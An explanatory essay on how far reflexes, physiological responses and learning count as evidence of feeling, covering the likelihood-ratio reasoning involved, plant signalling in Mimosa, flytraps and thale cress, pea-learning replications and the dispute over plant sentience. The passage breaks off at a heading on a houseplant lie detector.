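# Reflexes, tears and withdrawal as evidence of mental states in plants, sponges, animals and people

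## What a bodily response can and cannot show about a mind

When something touches a leaf of the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, the leaflets fold together within seconds. The movement resembles the flinch of a person who touches a hot pan, and because the heat hurts the person, an observer may infer that the plant dislikes the touch. Biologists and doctors also have to judge whether a visible reaction indicates a feeling. Sponges contract when something disturbs them, animals with a severed spinal cord still draw a leg away from a pinch, and patients under general anaesthetic sometimes shed tears during surgery. Observers have attributed feelings to bodies that almost certainly had none, and they have also dismissed as automatic the reactions of beings that were probably in pain.

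The difficulty of inferring a mental state from a bodily response is one form of what philosophers call the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* explains that some philosophers think the problem arises because people mostly know their own thoughts and feelings directly but learn of anyone else's only through behaviour. Other people can at least describe what they feel, but a plant, a sponge or an unconscious patient cannot, so any argument about their mental states has to rely much more on bodily responses.

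### The main terms

Subjective experience means any felt state, such as a toothache or the sight of a blue sky. A state is felt if there is something it is like to be in it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Sentience is the capacity for felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pleasure or pain. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, warn that other writers use "sentience" for subjective experience of every kind. The difference matters because an animal might in principle experience colours without being able to suffer.

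Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli, such as extreme heat, intense pressure or toxic chemicals. The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition appears in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, treats it as a process in the nervous system, so strictly only creatures with nerves have it. It may raise blood pressure or trigger a withdrawal movement, but it does not necessarily cause pain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has surveyed the evidence on invertebrate sentience, also uses a looser sense that covers any organism able to respond to potentially damaging stimuli. A plant that reacts to a wound would have nociception only in this looser sense.

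A reflex is an automatic response to a stimulus and follows a fixed pathway. In the knee jerk, for example, the pathway lies entirely within the spinal cord. Rethink Priorities notes that such reflexes still occur in people paralyzed from the neck down, who do not consciously perceive the stimulus.

A physiological response is a change in the body, such as in pulse, sweating, tears, hormones or electrical activity. It is called autonomic when it is brought about by the nerves that control organs and glands. Pain in humans usually comes with several of these responses, including a faster heartbeat, wider pupils and quicker breathing, but they are not the pain itself. Schukraft, who examined the philosophy of the question for Rethink Priorities, points out that anyone who defines pain as a set of bodily changes can no longer explain those changes in the natural way, by saying that the heart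 races because something hurts. The definition would also miss why pain matters morally, which is that it feels bad. Bodily changes are at most indicators, meaning observable features that people take as evidence of a mental state.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Someone who sees a bodily response may conclude that the being can feel, that it is feeling something now, or that it is feeling something specific, such as fear. People slide easily from one of these conclusions to another.

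It is an open question whether the mimosa and the sponge can feel at all. In *Animal Consciousness*, Allen-Hermanson calls the problem of which animals are sentient the "distribution question" and distinguishes it from the problem of what their experience is like.

Nobody doubts that a surgical patient is able to feel, only whether the patient feels anything during the operation. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review of how researchers infer suffering in animals, and give an example of how hard it is to respect. Researchers who wanted a less unpleasant gas for killing piglets recorded the animals' brain activity as the gas took effect, in some cases until the trace went flat. But the piglets were already under anaesthetic, so the recordings showed that the gas suppresses brain activity, but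 not when a piglet that started out awake would stop feeling.

A bodily response may not show which particular feeling is behind it. A galloping horse may be playing, panicking or reacting to a drug, since opioids and some stimulants make horses move more. Sinmez and colleagues cite a pharmacologist who distinguishes horses "running happy" from horses "running scared", though the running looks much the same. People get goosebumps from music they love as well as from things that threaten them. Even firm evidence that a being has some experience doesn't show which kinds it has. Mason and Lavery point to people who cannot feel pain, because they lack the receptors or because their brains process the signals differently, but who still see, hear and feel pleasure.

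### The argument from analogy

The most familiar way to infer a feeling from a response is by analogy. I withdraw when I hurt, and another organism withdraws, so it hurts too. John Stuart Mill gave a well-known statement of this argument in 1865. He believed that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him. The mimosa shows something like those signs, but its body is nothing like a person's, with no muscles, nerves or brain.

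Schukraft sets out the general form of an argument from analogy. If two things share a set of properties and one of them has a further property, the other probably has it too. Such arguments are stronger when the properties have occurred together in more cases, but each person can check only one case of feelings, their own. Schukraft concludes that analogy alone is probably not enough for anyone to know that even other humans feel pain.

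According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alec Hyslop, a philosopher who defends the argument, warned against assuming that like effects have like causes, since another body's behaviour may have a purely physical cause. The sound principle is that like causes have like effects. If certain physical states of my body cause my pain, similar physical states in another body should cause similar pain. On this version, the relevant evidence is how closely the inner workings match, and an outward movement such as a reflex is useful only as a clue to them.

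Many philosophers now prefer to argue from the best explanation. Other people cry out when they cut themselves and later bandage the wound, and the simplest explanation is that the cut hurts. This inference is reasonable unless further evidence undermines it. In Schukraft's example, an investigator looks inside the heads of many other people and finds crude devices that receive signals from a robotics factory. Pain is then no longer a reasonable explanation, even though the behaviour has not changed.

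Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, combines the two approaches. He imagines an intelligent being with no experiences. It could explain nearly everything humans do in terms of beliefs, desires, plans and brain processes, and would have no reason to add that some of these states feel like something. Humans add it because they know it from their own case, and they extend it to others whose behaviour seems to come from the same kind of state. Mckilliam compares this to picking chillies. Somebody who tastes one hot chilli expects the others on the bush to be hot, because the same plant produced them under the same conditions. If a gardener turns out to have grafted a different strain onto one side, the expectation loses its basis for that side. He argues that a profound difference in mechanism likewise removes the basis for inferring experience from behaviour.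 This does not show that experience is absent, just as the chillies on the grafted side may still be hot.

How different a mechanism must be before a response stops being evidence of a mental state is disputed. Mckilliam holds that the relevant likeness is in cognitive organisation and does not require the same physical material. If he is right, a plant's lack of nerves does not by itself settle whether it can feel. But anyone who thinks the mimosa feels the touch would need to show that something in the plant performs a function comparable to that of nerves, and the folding of the leaf does not show that.

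Inferring a mental state from a bodily response becomes less secure the more a species differs from humans. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, in a textbook of 1894, described the study of animal minds as two inductive steps, from oneself to other people and then from people to other species. Sinmez and colleagues add that inferences from human brain activity to animal feeling weaken as species differ in anatomy, senses and behaviour. Missing signs are also weaker evidence in species less like humans. An insect cannot grimace because it has a hard outer skeleton, so the lack of a grimace is no evidence that it feels nothing.

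### How far an observation should move a belief

Analogy gives a rough sense that some signs are better than others. Probability theory gives a way to state how much better. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the response if the mental state is present ÷ probability of the response if it is absent

A ratio of 1 means that the response is equally probable with or without the mental state, so observing it should not change how probable the state seems. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the response supports the mental state. Using the ratio also requires a prior probability, which is how probable the state seemed before the observation. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

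As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 kinds of being are sentient, and that 99% of the sentient kinds and 95% of the others withdraw from harm. Then 99 sentient kinds and 855 non-sentient kinds withdraw, 954 altogether. If an observer knows only that a being withdraws, the probability that it is sentient is 99 out of 954, or about 10.4%, barely higher than the 10% before the observation.

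If 100 of 1,000 kinds are sentient, and an indicator occurs in 60% of the sentient kinds and 5% of the others, then 60 sentient kinds and 45 non-sentient ones have it. The probability that a kind with the indicator is sentient is therefore 60 out of 105, or about 57%.

| Indicator (invented figures) | Sentient kinds that show it | Non-sentient kinds that show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sentience if present | Probability of sentience if absent |
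|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| More selective indicator | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4.5% |

The second indicator is far better evidence of sentience than withdrawal from harm, even though it is much less common among sentient beings. Nearly everything that feels pain pulls away from harm, but the value of this response as evidence depends on how often things that feel nothing pull away too. Rethink Priorities judges simple withdrawal to be nearly uninformative because many single-celled organisms move away from toxins and the reflex can occur in comatose patients.

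The last column shows that a sign's absence can be strong evidence even when its presence is weak evidence. Rethink Priorities makes this point about physiological responses, and regards an organism's complete lack of such responses to harmful stimuli as strong evidence that it feels no pain. According to Sinmez and colleagues, however, a negative finding is informative only if the study could reasonably have detected the effect. A patient given a muscle-blocking drug will not pull away even if they feel pain, and prey animals such as horses may hide signs of pain.

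In practice nobody can count the sentient kinds, because researchers are still trying to find out which kinds are sentient. They can estimate how often a response occurs without feeling by looking for it in negative controls, subjects they assume lack the mental state. The prior probability that a kind is sentient has to come from other evidence. Seth and Dienes (2017), in *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, propose basing it on anatomy and brain activity, and stating it openly so that others can challenge it. They would accept weaker behavioural evidence for an octopus than for its relative the nautilus, because the octopus has a higher prior.

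Others doubt that the numbers can be known. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, list eight criteria for judging whether animals such as crabs and shrimps are sentient. They decline to give the criteria numerical weights because, they argue, we don't yet know how much stronger one is than another. That seems right for exact values, but the ratio is still useful without them, because anyone who uses it to assess a response must ask how often that response would occur in a being that feels nothing.

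### Several signs from one pathway

Bodily responses usually occur together. An injured animal may pull away, breathe faster and have a racing pulse. Together, these signs would be strong evidence of sentience if they were independent. Starting from a prior of 10%, three independent indicators with a likelihood ratio of 12 each would raise the probability of sentience to about 99.5%.

Independence here means that seeing one sign does not make the next more probable among sentient beings, nor among non-sentient beings. Signs that share a pathway are not independent. For example, if a single discharge of the autonomic nerves speeds the heart, widens the pupils and starts the sweat glands, an observer who has seen the pulse rise can expect the other two changes whether or not the being feels anything. Their ratios are therefore close to 1, and the probability of sentience stays near 57%, where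 the first sign put it.

In *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, Irvine (2022) found this kind of overlap among the eight criteria of Crump and colleagues. One criterion requires nerve pathways that connect harm receptors to brain regions that combine information from several senses. Any animal that meets it also meets two others, because it must have both the receptors and the brain regions. Another criterion is met if the body's own chemicals or outside drugs dampen the response to harm. Animals that can detect harm always seem to have a system for damping the signal, so meeting this criterion adds little evidence. Irvine notes that the roundworm *C. elegans* meets three of the eight, which is enough to count as "substantial evidence" of sentience, although she thinks the worm is probably not sentient.

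In reply, Crump and colleagues accept that the criteria are not all independent. They still defend a long list, because researchers disagree about which indicators are best, and because more lines of evidence make it less likely that an animal could show the whole profile without feeling. The defence works only to the extent that the lines of evidence could have given different results. Sinmez and colleagues propose giving findings more weight together when each constrains a different alternative explanation, and not counting correlated measures of the same response as separate support.

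### Why weak evidence for feeling is not evidence against it

Calling a response "only a reflex" means that it would have happened with or without a feeling. Its likelihood ratio is then about 1, so it leaves the prior probability of sentience about where it was. A prior of 10% stays at about 10%, and with withdrawal at the invented rates above, a prior of 95% stays at about 95%. The reflex is therefore not evidence for or against feeling. Evidence against feeling would have to be an observation that is more probable in beings that do not feel.

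The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* describes sceptics as typically questioning the quality of the evidence, not usually arguing that animals lack experience. For example, Mason and Lavery count withdrawal from harm among the "red herrings" in the debate over fish pain, and say they have not yet seen strong evidence that fish are definitely sentient. But they also study the welfare of zebrafish, and treat fish as though they can suffer.

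## Plants that fold, snap and signal when touched or wounded

Biologists have traced most of the steps by which Mimosa folds its leaves, the Venus flytrap closes on an insect, and thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a standard laboratory plant, reacts to a wound. They have also tested whether plants can learn and how anaesthetics affect them. Some researchers think the results make plant sentience a serious possibility, while others think the results have no bearing on it.

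### From a touch to a folded leaf

A Mimosa leaf has a stalk that divides into several ribs, and each rib carries two rows of small leaflets. Every leaflet, rib and stalk has a swollen joint, called a pulvinus, at its base. The leaf folds because cells on one side of these joints suddenly lose water.

Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and the process starts when a touch changes that voltage. *Mechanical Signaling in the Sensitive Plant Mimosa pudica L*, a review, describes bright red cells on the leaflet joints that produce a voltage change when pressed and connect directly to the cells that move the leaflet. They are probably touch sensors, though it is still unclear how they turn pressure into an electrical signal.

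The touch sets off an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the leaf's cells. In *Calcium-mediated rapid movements defend against herbivorous insects in Mimosa pudica* (2022), Hagihara, Mano and colleagues followed this pulse in plants engineered to make a protein that glows when calcium rises inside a cell. When they touched the tip of a rib with forceps, the pulse and a wave of calcium moved along the rib together at 5 to 6 millimetres per second.

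Once the signal reaches a joint, calcium rises in the joint's cells. When the team cut leaves with scissors, this happened up to 0.15 seconds before the leaflet moved. Potassium and chloride flow out of the cells on one side of the joint, and water follows by osmosis. This lowers turgor, the outward pressure of water on the cell wall that keeps a plant cell stiff, so the cells shrink and the joint bends. *Plant Movement Response to Environmental Mechanical Stimulation Toward Understanding Predator Defense* treats the loss of potassium and chloride as a well-confirmed step before the loss of pressure, but notes that biologists are still working out how the water gets out so fast. Calcium seems essential, because when Hagihara and colleagues treated leaves with lanthanum, which blocks calcium channels, a cut produced neither the rise in calcium in the joint nor the movement.

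A wound has wider effects than a touch. The action potential from a touch cannot pass the joint at the base of the rib, so only that part of the leaf folds. Cutting or burning produces an action potential and then a slower, longer-lasting electrical change, the variation potential, which can pass through the joints and fold leaves elsewhere on the plant. The variation potential seems to depend on chemicals that leak from damaged cells into the plant's water vessels. A touch that breaks no cells would not release them, so the wider folding need not be a reaction to greater pain.

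Biologists had long guessed that folding protects the plant from insects, and Hagihara and colleagues tested this in two ways. They gave grasshoppers a choice between normal leaves and leaves paralysed with lanthanum. Because lanthanum might have changed the taste, they also used gene editing to produce plants without joints, which could not fold.

| Leaves | Weight lost to grasshoppers | Average time grasshoppers spent on them |
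|---|---|---|
| Treated with water | 18.9% | 75 minutes |
| Treated with lanthanum | 38.0% | 161 minutes |
| Normal plants | 15.3% | 80 minutes |
| Gene-edited plants without joints | 30.7% | 143 minutes |

In both experiments, the leaves that could not move lost about twice as much as those that could. These were laboratory tests, and Hagihara and colleagues say the explanation still needs checking in the field.

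The gene-edited plants still sent electrical signals after a wound, but their leaves stayed open. Anyone who took folding as a sign of pain would have to conclude that only the normal plants felt it, even though both sent wound signals. Cold, electric shocks and darkness can also cause folding, so it is not specific to harm. Darkness works through different groups of motor cells.

The flow of ions and water explains the folding without mention of a feeling. That doesn't rule out a feeling, because a physiologist could describe a person's flinch the same way. In people, though, the signals that cause the flinch also reach the brain, where large networks produce pain.

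### The Venus flytrap and wounded thale cress

The Venus flytrap uses similar signals to catch food. *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* (Scherzer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how they start at the six trigger hairs on the trap's inner surface. When an insect bends a hair by more than about three degrees, channels at its base open and calcium enters the cells. If enough enters, a calcium wave and an action potential spread across the whole trap. The voltage inside the cells rises from about −120 millivolts to about −20 and then falls back. This pulse lasts about a second, compared with more than a minute in thale cress and most other plants.

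It takes two pulses to close the trap. From the third pulse onwards the trap makes jasmonate, a hormone that many plants use in defence, and after five it produces digestive enzymes and the proteins that take up nutrients from the prey. This is useful because the plant makes its enzymes only when something in the trap keeps moving. Researchers often say that the plant counts, but this does not imply that it is aware of a number. A substance that builds up with each pulse and drains away in between could produce the same result.

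Thale cress sends a warning signal through its tissues when bitten, though it has no moving parts that react. Scherzer and colleagues summarise the experiments in *Glutamate triggers long-distance, calcium-based plant defense signaling* (Masatsugu Toyota and colleagues, 2018). Damaged cells release glutamate, an amino acid that also carries signals between nerve cells in animals. The glutamate reaches receptor channels on neighbouring cells, which let calcium in. A wave of calcium and an electrical signal then travel through the veins to other leaves. Applying glutamate to a leaf with an existing cut set off the same two signals. Mutant plants that lack these receptors still react around the wound, but the signal does not leave the damaged leaf.

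The distant leaves respond by producing jasmonate and other defensive substances before any insect reaches them. This response is more elaborate than a local reaction because an injury in one place changes the whole plant. But co-ordination across a body does not require feeling, since hormones in the human bloodstream also change distant organs without the person noticing.

### How far plant signals resemble nerve signals

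According to the argument that like causes have like effects, plant signals are some evidence of pain if they work like the signals behind human pain. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) compare the two in *Debunking a myth*. They regard the variation potential as the closest thing plants have to the nerve signals that report injury in animals, but they find little resemblance. The variation potential travels at about a millimetre per second, whereas the slow injury signals in human nerves travel at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. It also fades with distance, and a plant needs between ten minutes and several hours before it can produce another. A nerve can fire many times a second, so its firing rate can indicate how severe an injury is, which a single slow wave cannot do.

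Mallatt and colleagues give a range of 4 to 60 centimetres per second for plant action potentials. The pulses that Hagihara and colleagues measured in Mimosa were slower than that. An action potential leaves an animal's nerve cell with about as much salt as before, but it causes a net loss of potassium and chloride from a plant cell. In Mimosa's joints, this loss of salt moves the leaf. Mallatt and colleagues suspect that plant action potentials evolved to regulate water and salt.

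Slowness is a weak objection to plant feeling, since nothing obvious about a feeling requires it to be quick. The lack of feedback is a more serious objection. Most researchers who study consciousness in animals think it depends on signals that pass back and forth between parts of the brain. Mallatt and colleagues report that nobody has detected such two-way electrical signalling in a plant. In thale cress, for example, the wound signal runs from the damaged leaf to the others, and no electrical reply is known. This objection would still apply if organisation mattered rather than physical material, as Mckilliam holds. But Mallatt and colleagues also say that plant electrical signals are far less well understood than those of animals, so feedback could exist that nobody has found.

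### Experiments on plant learning

If plants change their behaviour through experience, their responses are less fixed than a simple reflex. The biologist Monica Gagliano has led the two best-known attempts to show that they do. The simpler one tested habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to something harmless. Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, repeatedly dropped potted Mimosa plants a short distance. The leaves folded at first, but less and less as the drops continued.

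The plants that stopped folding their leaves when dropped were still able to fold them. According to National Geographic, the researchers tested for exhaustion by putting some of the plants in a shaker after 60 drops, and the leaves promptly folded again. When the researchers dropped the plants again over the following weeks, the leaves stayed open, even after 28 days. The effect also persisted in plants moved from dim to bright light or from bright to dim. Folding reduces the light a plant receives, so it benefits from not folding at every harmless jolt. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli* (2021) adds that if folding is a defence, the plant should not habituate to real damage.

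The shaker test is good evidence against complete exhaustion but weaker evidence against partial exhaustion, because shaking may be a stronger stimulus than a drop, and a tired leaf might respond only to the stronger one. The 28-day result is harder to explain by tiredness, since the plants had weeks to recover. The plants probably changed in some lasting way. But habituation is among the simplest kinds of learning, and according to Mallatt and colleagues, single cells can learn at this level.

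*Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported the second experiment and made a bolder claim, that pea seedlings can learn by association. This means coming to treat one thing as a sign of another, as Ivan Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. In the pea experiment, light replaced the food, because seedlings grow towards it, and a breeze from a small fan replaced the sound.

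Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube with a light and a fan on the arms. Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes, and the light came on for the last 30 of those and stayed on for another 30. The fan and the light were always on the same arm for some plants and always on opposite arms for others. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, the light stayed off. Some seedlings had no breeze either, and all of these grew into the arm where the light had last been. The rest had a breeze placed so that, going by their training, the light would be on the other arm, and about two-thirds of them grew into that arm.

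The groups were small, but in one comparison of 13 plants with the fan and 9 without it, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was only 0.0017.

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with 203 scorable seedlings in the main groups, compared with 73 in the original. An observer who did not know how each plant had been trained scored them. Markel found no significant effect of the fan, whether it had been on the same arm as the light (p = 0.335) or the opposite arm (p = 0.387).

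Markel also failed to find the behaviour that the test relies on. In the original study, every trained plant left without a breeze grew towards where the light had last shone, but in Markel's, such plants showed only a slight tendency to do so. *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) argued that this made his procedure unsuitable, because the light has to produce a response every time before a plant can learn to expect it. *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (Markel, 2020) replied that the differences between the two set-ups could not account for his result.

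Gagliano and colleagues are right that a small effect of training is hard to detect if seedlings choose an arm almost at random, and Markel accepts this. He also had to use a different variety of pea, and he excluded about 40% of his plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. His experiment therefore does not show that peas cannot learn, but it leaves the original claim without independent confirmation and raises doubts about whether untrained growth is as reliable as the claim requires.

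Other evidence for associative learning in plants is no stronger. Mallatt and colleagues discuss an experiment in which wild strawberries received nutrients either in light or in shade. Plants that had found nutrients in the light later grew more mass in lit patches, as predicted, but not more shoots. A chemical treatment meant to erase what they had learned had the opposite of the expected effect. In a 2023 review, Baciadonna, Macri and Giurfa found that reports of associative learning in plants either lacked essential controls or could not be replicated. They conclude that associative learning has not yet been demonstrated in plants, though they would like to see more experiments.

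A successful replication in peas would be a remarkable discovery about plants but only weak evidence that they feel, much weaker than the publicity around such experiments suggests. Mallatt and colleagues point out that a rat's spinal cord can learn a simple association after surgeons have cut it off from the brain. If the isolated cord feels nothing, as most researchers believe, this kind of learning can occur without feeling. Markel also notes that learning does not imply consciousness.

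### What anaesthetics do to plants

General anaesthetics make people unconscious, and they also stop plants from moving. The French physiologist Claude Bernard exposed Mimosa to ether vapour and reported in 1878 that its leaves no longer folded when touched. Charles Darwin had already seen ether and chloroform stop the movements of the Venus flytrap and of the sundew, another carnivorous plant. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of this research, all these plants recover within minutes of the vapour clearing. Bernard concluded that plants and animals must share some basic property of life that anaesthetics disrupt.

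Ken Yokawa and colleagues (2018) kept flytraps in air containing 15% ether for an hour and found that touching the trigger hairs no longer produced action potentials. Andrej Pavlovič and colleagues (2020) found that ether also interferes with the flytrap's jasmonate signals. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, weakens Mimosa's response to the heat of a lit match.

Scherzer and colleagues found that ether stops the flytrap's calcium signal from leaving the trigger hair. They bent a hair once a minute while about 15% ether filled the chamber. After two minutes the calcium wave covered only the area around the hairs, and two minutes later it did not leave the hair at all. Calcium within the hair still rose and fell almost as before, so the hair was still detecting the touch. Glutamate, which normally sets off a wave of its own, had no effect under ether even at four times the usual concentration.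 The wave began to reappear about seven minutes after fresh air returned and was back to normal about four minutes later. They suspect that ether blocks the trap's glutamate-receptor channels, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Some researchers have taken the effect of anaesthetics as a sign of plant consciousness. They reason that because these drugs remove consciousness in people, a plant that stops responding when given them may have lost consciousness too. *Anaesthetics and plants*, a 2021 article supporting this research, says that the loss of awareness seen in people "could also be hypothesised to occur for plants".

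Anaesthetics stop responses in unconscious organisms as well as conscious ones, so their effect on Mimosa is weak evidence that the plant is conscious. *Sending Plants to Sleep*, an 1877 report on the Paris experiments, describes ether halting the germination of watercress seeds and making brewer's yeast dormant. If ether does this to seeds and yeast, we would expect it to stop a Mimosa leaf from folding whether or not the plant feels anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

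Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, explain why anesthetics affect so many kinds of life. Ether and similar substances dissolve in fat and probably act on the fatty membranes around cells. They alter how many ion channels work, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. They also disrupt microtubules, which are part of the cell's internal skeleton, and probably slow the mitochondria that supply its energy. A plant that cannot move ions properly cannot produce action potentials, which Mimosa needs to fold when touched.

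In people, the same drugs act on nerve cells, which communicate with one another. Draguhn and colleagues explain that people lose consciousness when activity in different parts of the brain is no longer co-ordinated, which can happen without silencing every cell. So ether has general effects on living cells and a further effect on brains, and the plant experiments show only the general ones. Draguhn and colleagues add that if a plant reacted chemically to an antidepressant, nobody would conclude that it had been depressed.

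Lidocaine numbs part of the body and leaves the patient fully awake, so its effect on Mimosa could not indicate a loss of consciousness even if plants were conscious. In animals, it blocks sodium channels in nerves. Plants lack the fast sodium channels that produce nerve impulses, so in Mimosa it presumably acts on something else.

Defenders of plant consciousness could reply to the example of yeast that it also loses awareness under ether. František Baluška, a plant biologist who worked with both Yokawa and Pavlovič, and the psychologist Arthur Reber have argued that every living cell is conscious. But then no living thing could serve as a negative control, and no experiment with ether could count for or against the theory. Mallatt and colleagues separately object that brain injuries reduce a person's consciousness while the loss of cells elsewhere in the body does not, which would be odd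 if each cell contributed its own share.

Baluška has also suggested that plants make their own painkillers, because stressed plants release ethylene and divinyl ether, which can both act as anaesthetics. Draguhn and colleagues think the idea deserves some investigation but doubt it. Plants produce ethylene throughout their lives to regulate growth and ageing, even when unharmed, and divinyl ether is involved in resistance to disease.

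*Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, published in July 2026, reports that ether also stops thale cress from bending towards light, by interfering with the movement of a growth hormone. This bending is a slow change in growth, unlike a leaf snapping shut, so the finding fits the view that anaesthetics disrupt plant cells in general.

### The dispute over plant sentience

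Popular belief in plant feelings owes much to Cleve Backster, who attached a polygraph to a houseplant in the 1960s, but the current academic dispute rests on other evidence. The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo have made the most careful case for taking plant sentience seriously, though they do not claim to have shown that plants are sentient. In *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (2021), they argue that plants behave more flexibly than most people assume, and that nobody should exclude them from the discussion in advance.

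Segundo-Ortin and Calvo give examples of plants choosing between several options or responding to more than one condition. Dodder, a parasitic vine, finds its hosts partly by smell and grows towards tomato in preference to wheat. The roots of thale cress start to bend upwards before they reach a layer of very salty soil. The leaves of the mallow *Lavatera cretica* turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without the sun to follow. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think that such behaviour cannot be a set of separate responses to single stimuli. They also discuss five influential theories of consciousness that they think do not require neurons. If consciousness is a biological adaptation, they reason, it might have evolved in plants in a form of its own.

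Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) put the case in *Plant sentience*, which drew 30 commentaries in the journal *Animal Sentience*. They blame the neglect of plants on the assumptions that plant behaviour is inflexible and that plants' electrical signals are unimportant. The evidence counts against both. Mimosa habituates, or at least changes its response for weeks, and thale cress needs a signal from a damaged leaf to defend its distant ones.

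The critics reply that behaviour can be flexible without being sentient. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in a commentary also titled *Plant sentience*, accuse Segundo-Ortin and Calvo of offering a false choice between hardwired plants and sentient ones, when much of biology lies between the two. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt and colleagues cite experiments in which amoebas and human cancer cells found their way through mazes. The cells broke down the attractive chemical around them, which left more of it ahead than behind, and then moved towards the higher concentration. This apparent planning required only a receptor, an enzyme and movement.

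Mallatt and colleagues would be more impressed by a plant that reached a goal without a trail to follow. Some jumping spiders can do this. In one experiment, a spider on top of a cylinder could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down to the ground, where the prey was out of sight, and choose between two winding routes. The prey was sealed in plastic, so there was no smell to follow. The spiders usually chose the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one, which suggests they had kept some representation of where the prey was. By contrast, dodder follows a scent, and roots follow a salt gradient. The mallow's leaves turn without sunlight to guide them, but an internal daily rhythm could explain that, and organisms of every kind have such rhythms.

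Calvo and Segundo-Ortin reasonably warn of double standards in *Plant sentience revisited*, their reply to the commentaries. Researchers count flexible choices and learning as evidence of sentience in crabs and bees, and it would be unfair to dismiss the same abilities in a plant only because it is a plant. Some tests also favour animals. Draguhn and colleagues list rubbing or guarding a wound and seeking out painkillers among the behaviours that indicate pain. A rooted plant cannot rub a wound, just as an insect cannot grimace, so the absence of either behaviour is not evidence against pain.

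The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2023) agrees that plants and animals should be held to the same standards, but thinks those standards count against plant sentience. In *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, he points out that animals also develop differently in different conditions, and nobody treats this as evidence that they are sentient. Much of what people call choice in plants is growth of this kind. A root that bends away from salt has changed how it develops, and saying it "decided" to is a metaphor. Birch contrasts plants with octopuses, in which researchers have clearly demonstrated indicators of pain first developed for mammals and identified parts of the nervous system that might plausibly support sentience.

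Birch's argument seems stronger to me, because he applies the same rule to both groups and there is still little evidence of mental states in plants. As with reflexes, that leaves the prior almost unchanged. Plants have no nervous system and no known feedback, which is a reason to start with a low prior.

### Plant "emotion" without feeling

Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, propose that plants have their own emotion system, which they call *emotus plantarum*, made up of the electrical and chemical signals that co-ordinate a plant's responses to its surroundings. In animals, emotions direct attention, influence decisions and prepare the body to act. Forsman and Jussila argue that these signals do a comparable job in plants, but that plants do not feel or experience anything because they have no brain.

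Forsman and Jussila's proposal draws on the psychological idea of core affect, a basic bodily state that varies in pleasantness and level of activation. A person can notice this state as a simple feeling. They suggest that plants have something similar, that it may have no connection to consciousness, and that researchers could detect it by measuring electrical signals. On this account, a wounded Mimosa that folds its leaves might have an emotion without feeling it.

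The idea separates what a response does from whether anyone feels it, but it is less clear what the word "emotion" adds. If any electrical signal that helps to co-ordinate a response counts as an emotion, then finding the signal establishes the emotion, and the theory predicts nothing that plant physiology did not. The word may also mislead, since most readers will take an emotion to be something felt. Some of the papers that Forsman and Jussila found in their search have titles such as *How do plants feel the heat?*, where "feel" only means that the plant detects a temperature and responds.

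Animal terms cause a milder form of this problem. In *Sensitive plant (Mimosa pudica) hiding time depends on individual and state*, Reed-Guy, Gehris and colleagues (2017) use "hiding time" to mean how long Mimosa's leaves stay closed, as though the plant were an animal sheltering from a predator. The term is convenient for comparing plants, and it does no harm if readers remember that a folded plant is not necessarily afraid.

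Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, chooses terms more carefully. She describes what the plant does, then identifies the mechanism, and only then asks whether a psychological term is justified. She allows that plants may have a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition if they combine several signals, select among alternative responses and use information from the past. But she finds no support for conscious or deliberate thought, and describes plant behaviour as regulation spread through the whole organism and shaped by evolution. By her method, Mimosa's folding is a defence that works through ions and water pressure, and its habituation might count as a simple use of past information, but neither description requires the plant to feel anything.

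### What would count as a test

Researchers have so far mostly tested whether plants can do things that conscious animals do. Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023) suggest that anyone who wants to demonstrate plant sentience should begin with a workable dissociation paradigm, a task in which conscious and unconscious processing lead to different behaviour. For instance, people can respond to some images without being aware of seeing them, so researchers can look for tasks that people perform differently when they are aware of the images. If an animal shows the same difference, that is better evidence of experience than success at the task alone.

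Nobody has yet designed a task of this kind for a plant. It would be difficult because researchers would need to know which plant abilities consciousness might improve, and they cannot ask a plant which signals it noticed. *A critical review of plant sentience* proposes looking for abilities that consciousness makes easier in animals, then testing whether they occur together in plants. It concludes that there is currently no evidence for plant sentience because nobody has run such tests.

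## A lie detector attached to a houseplant

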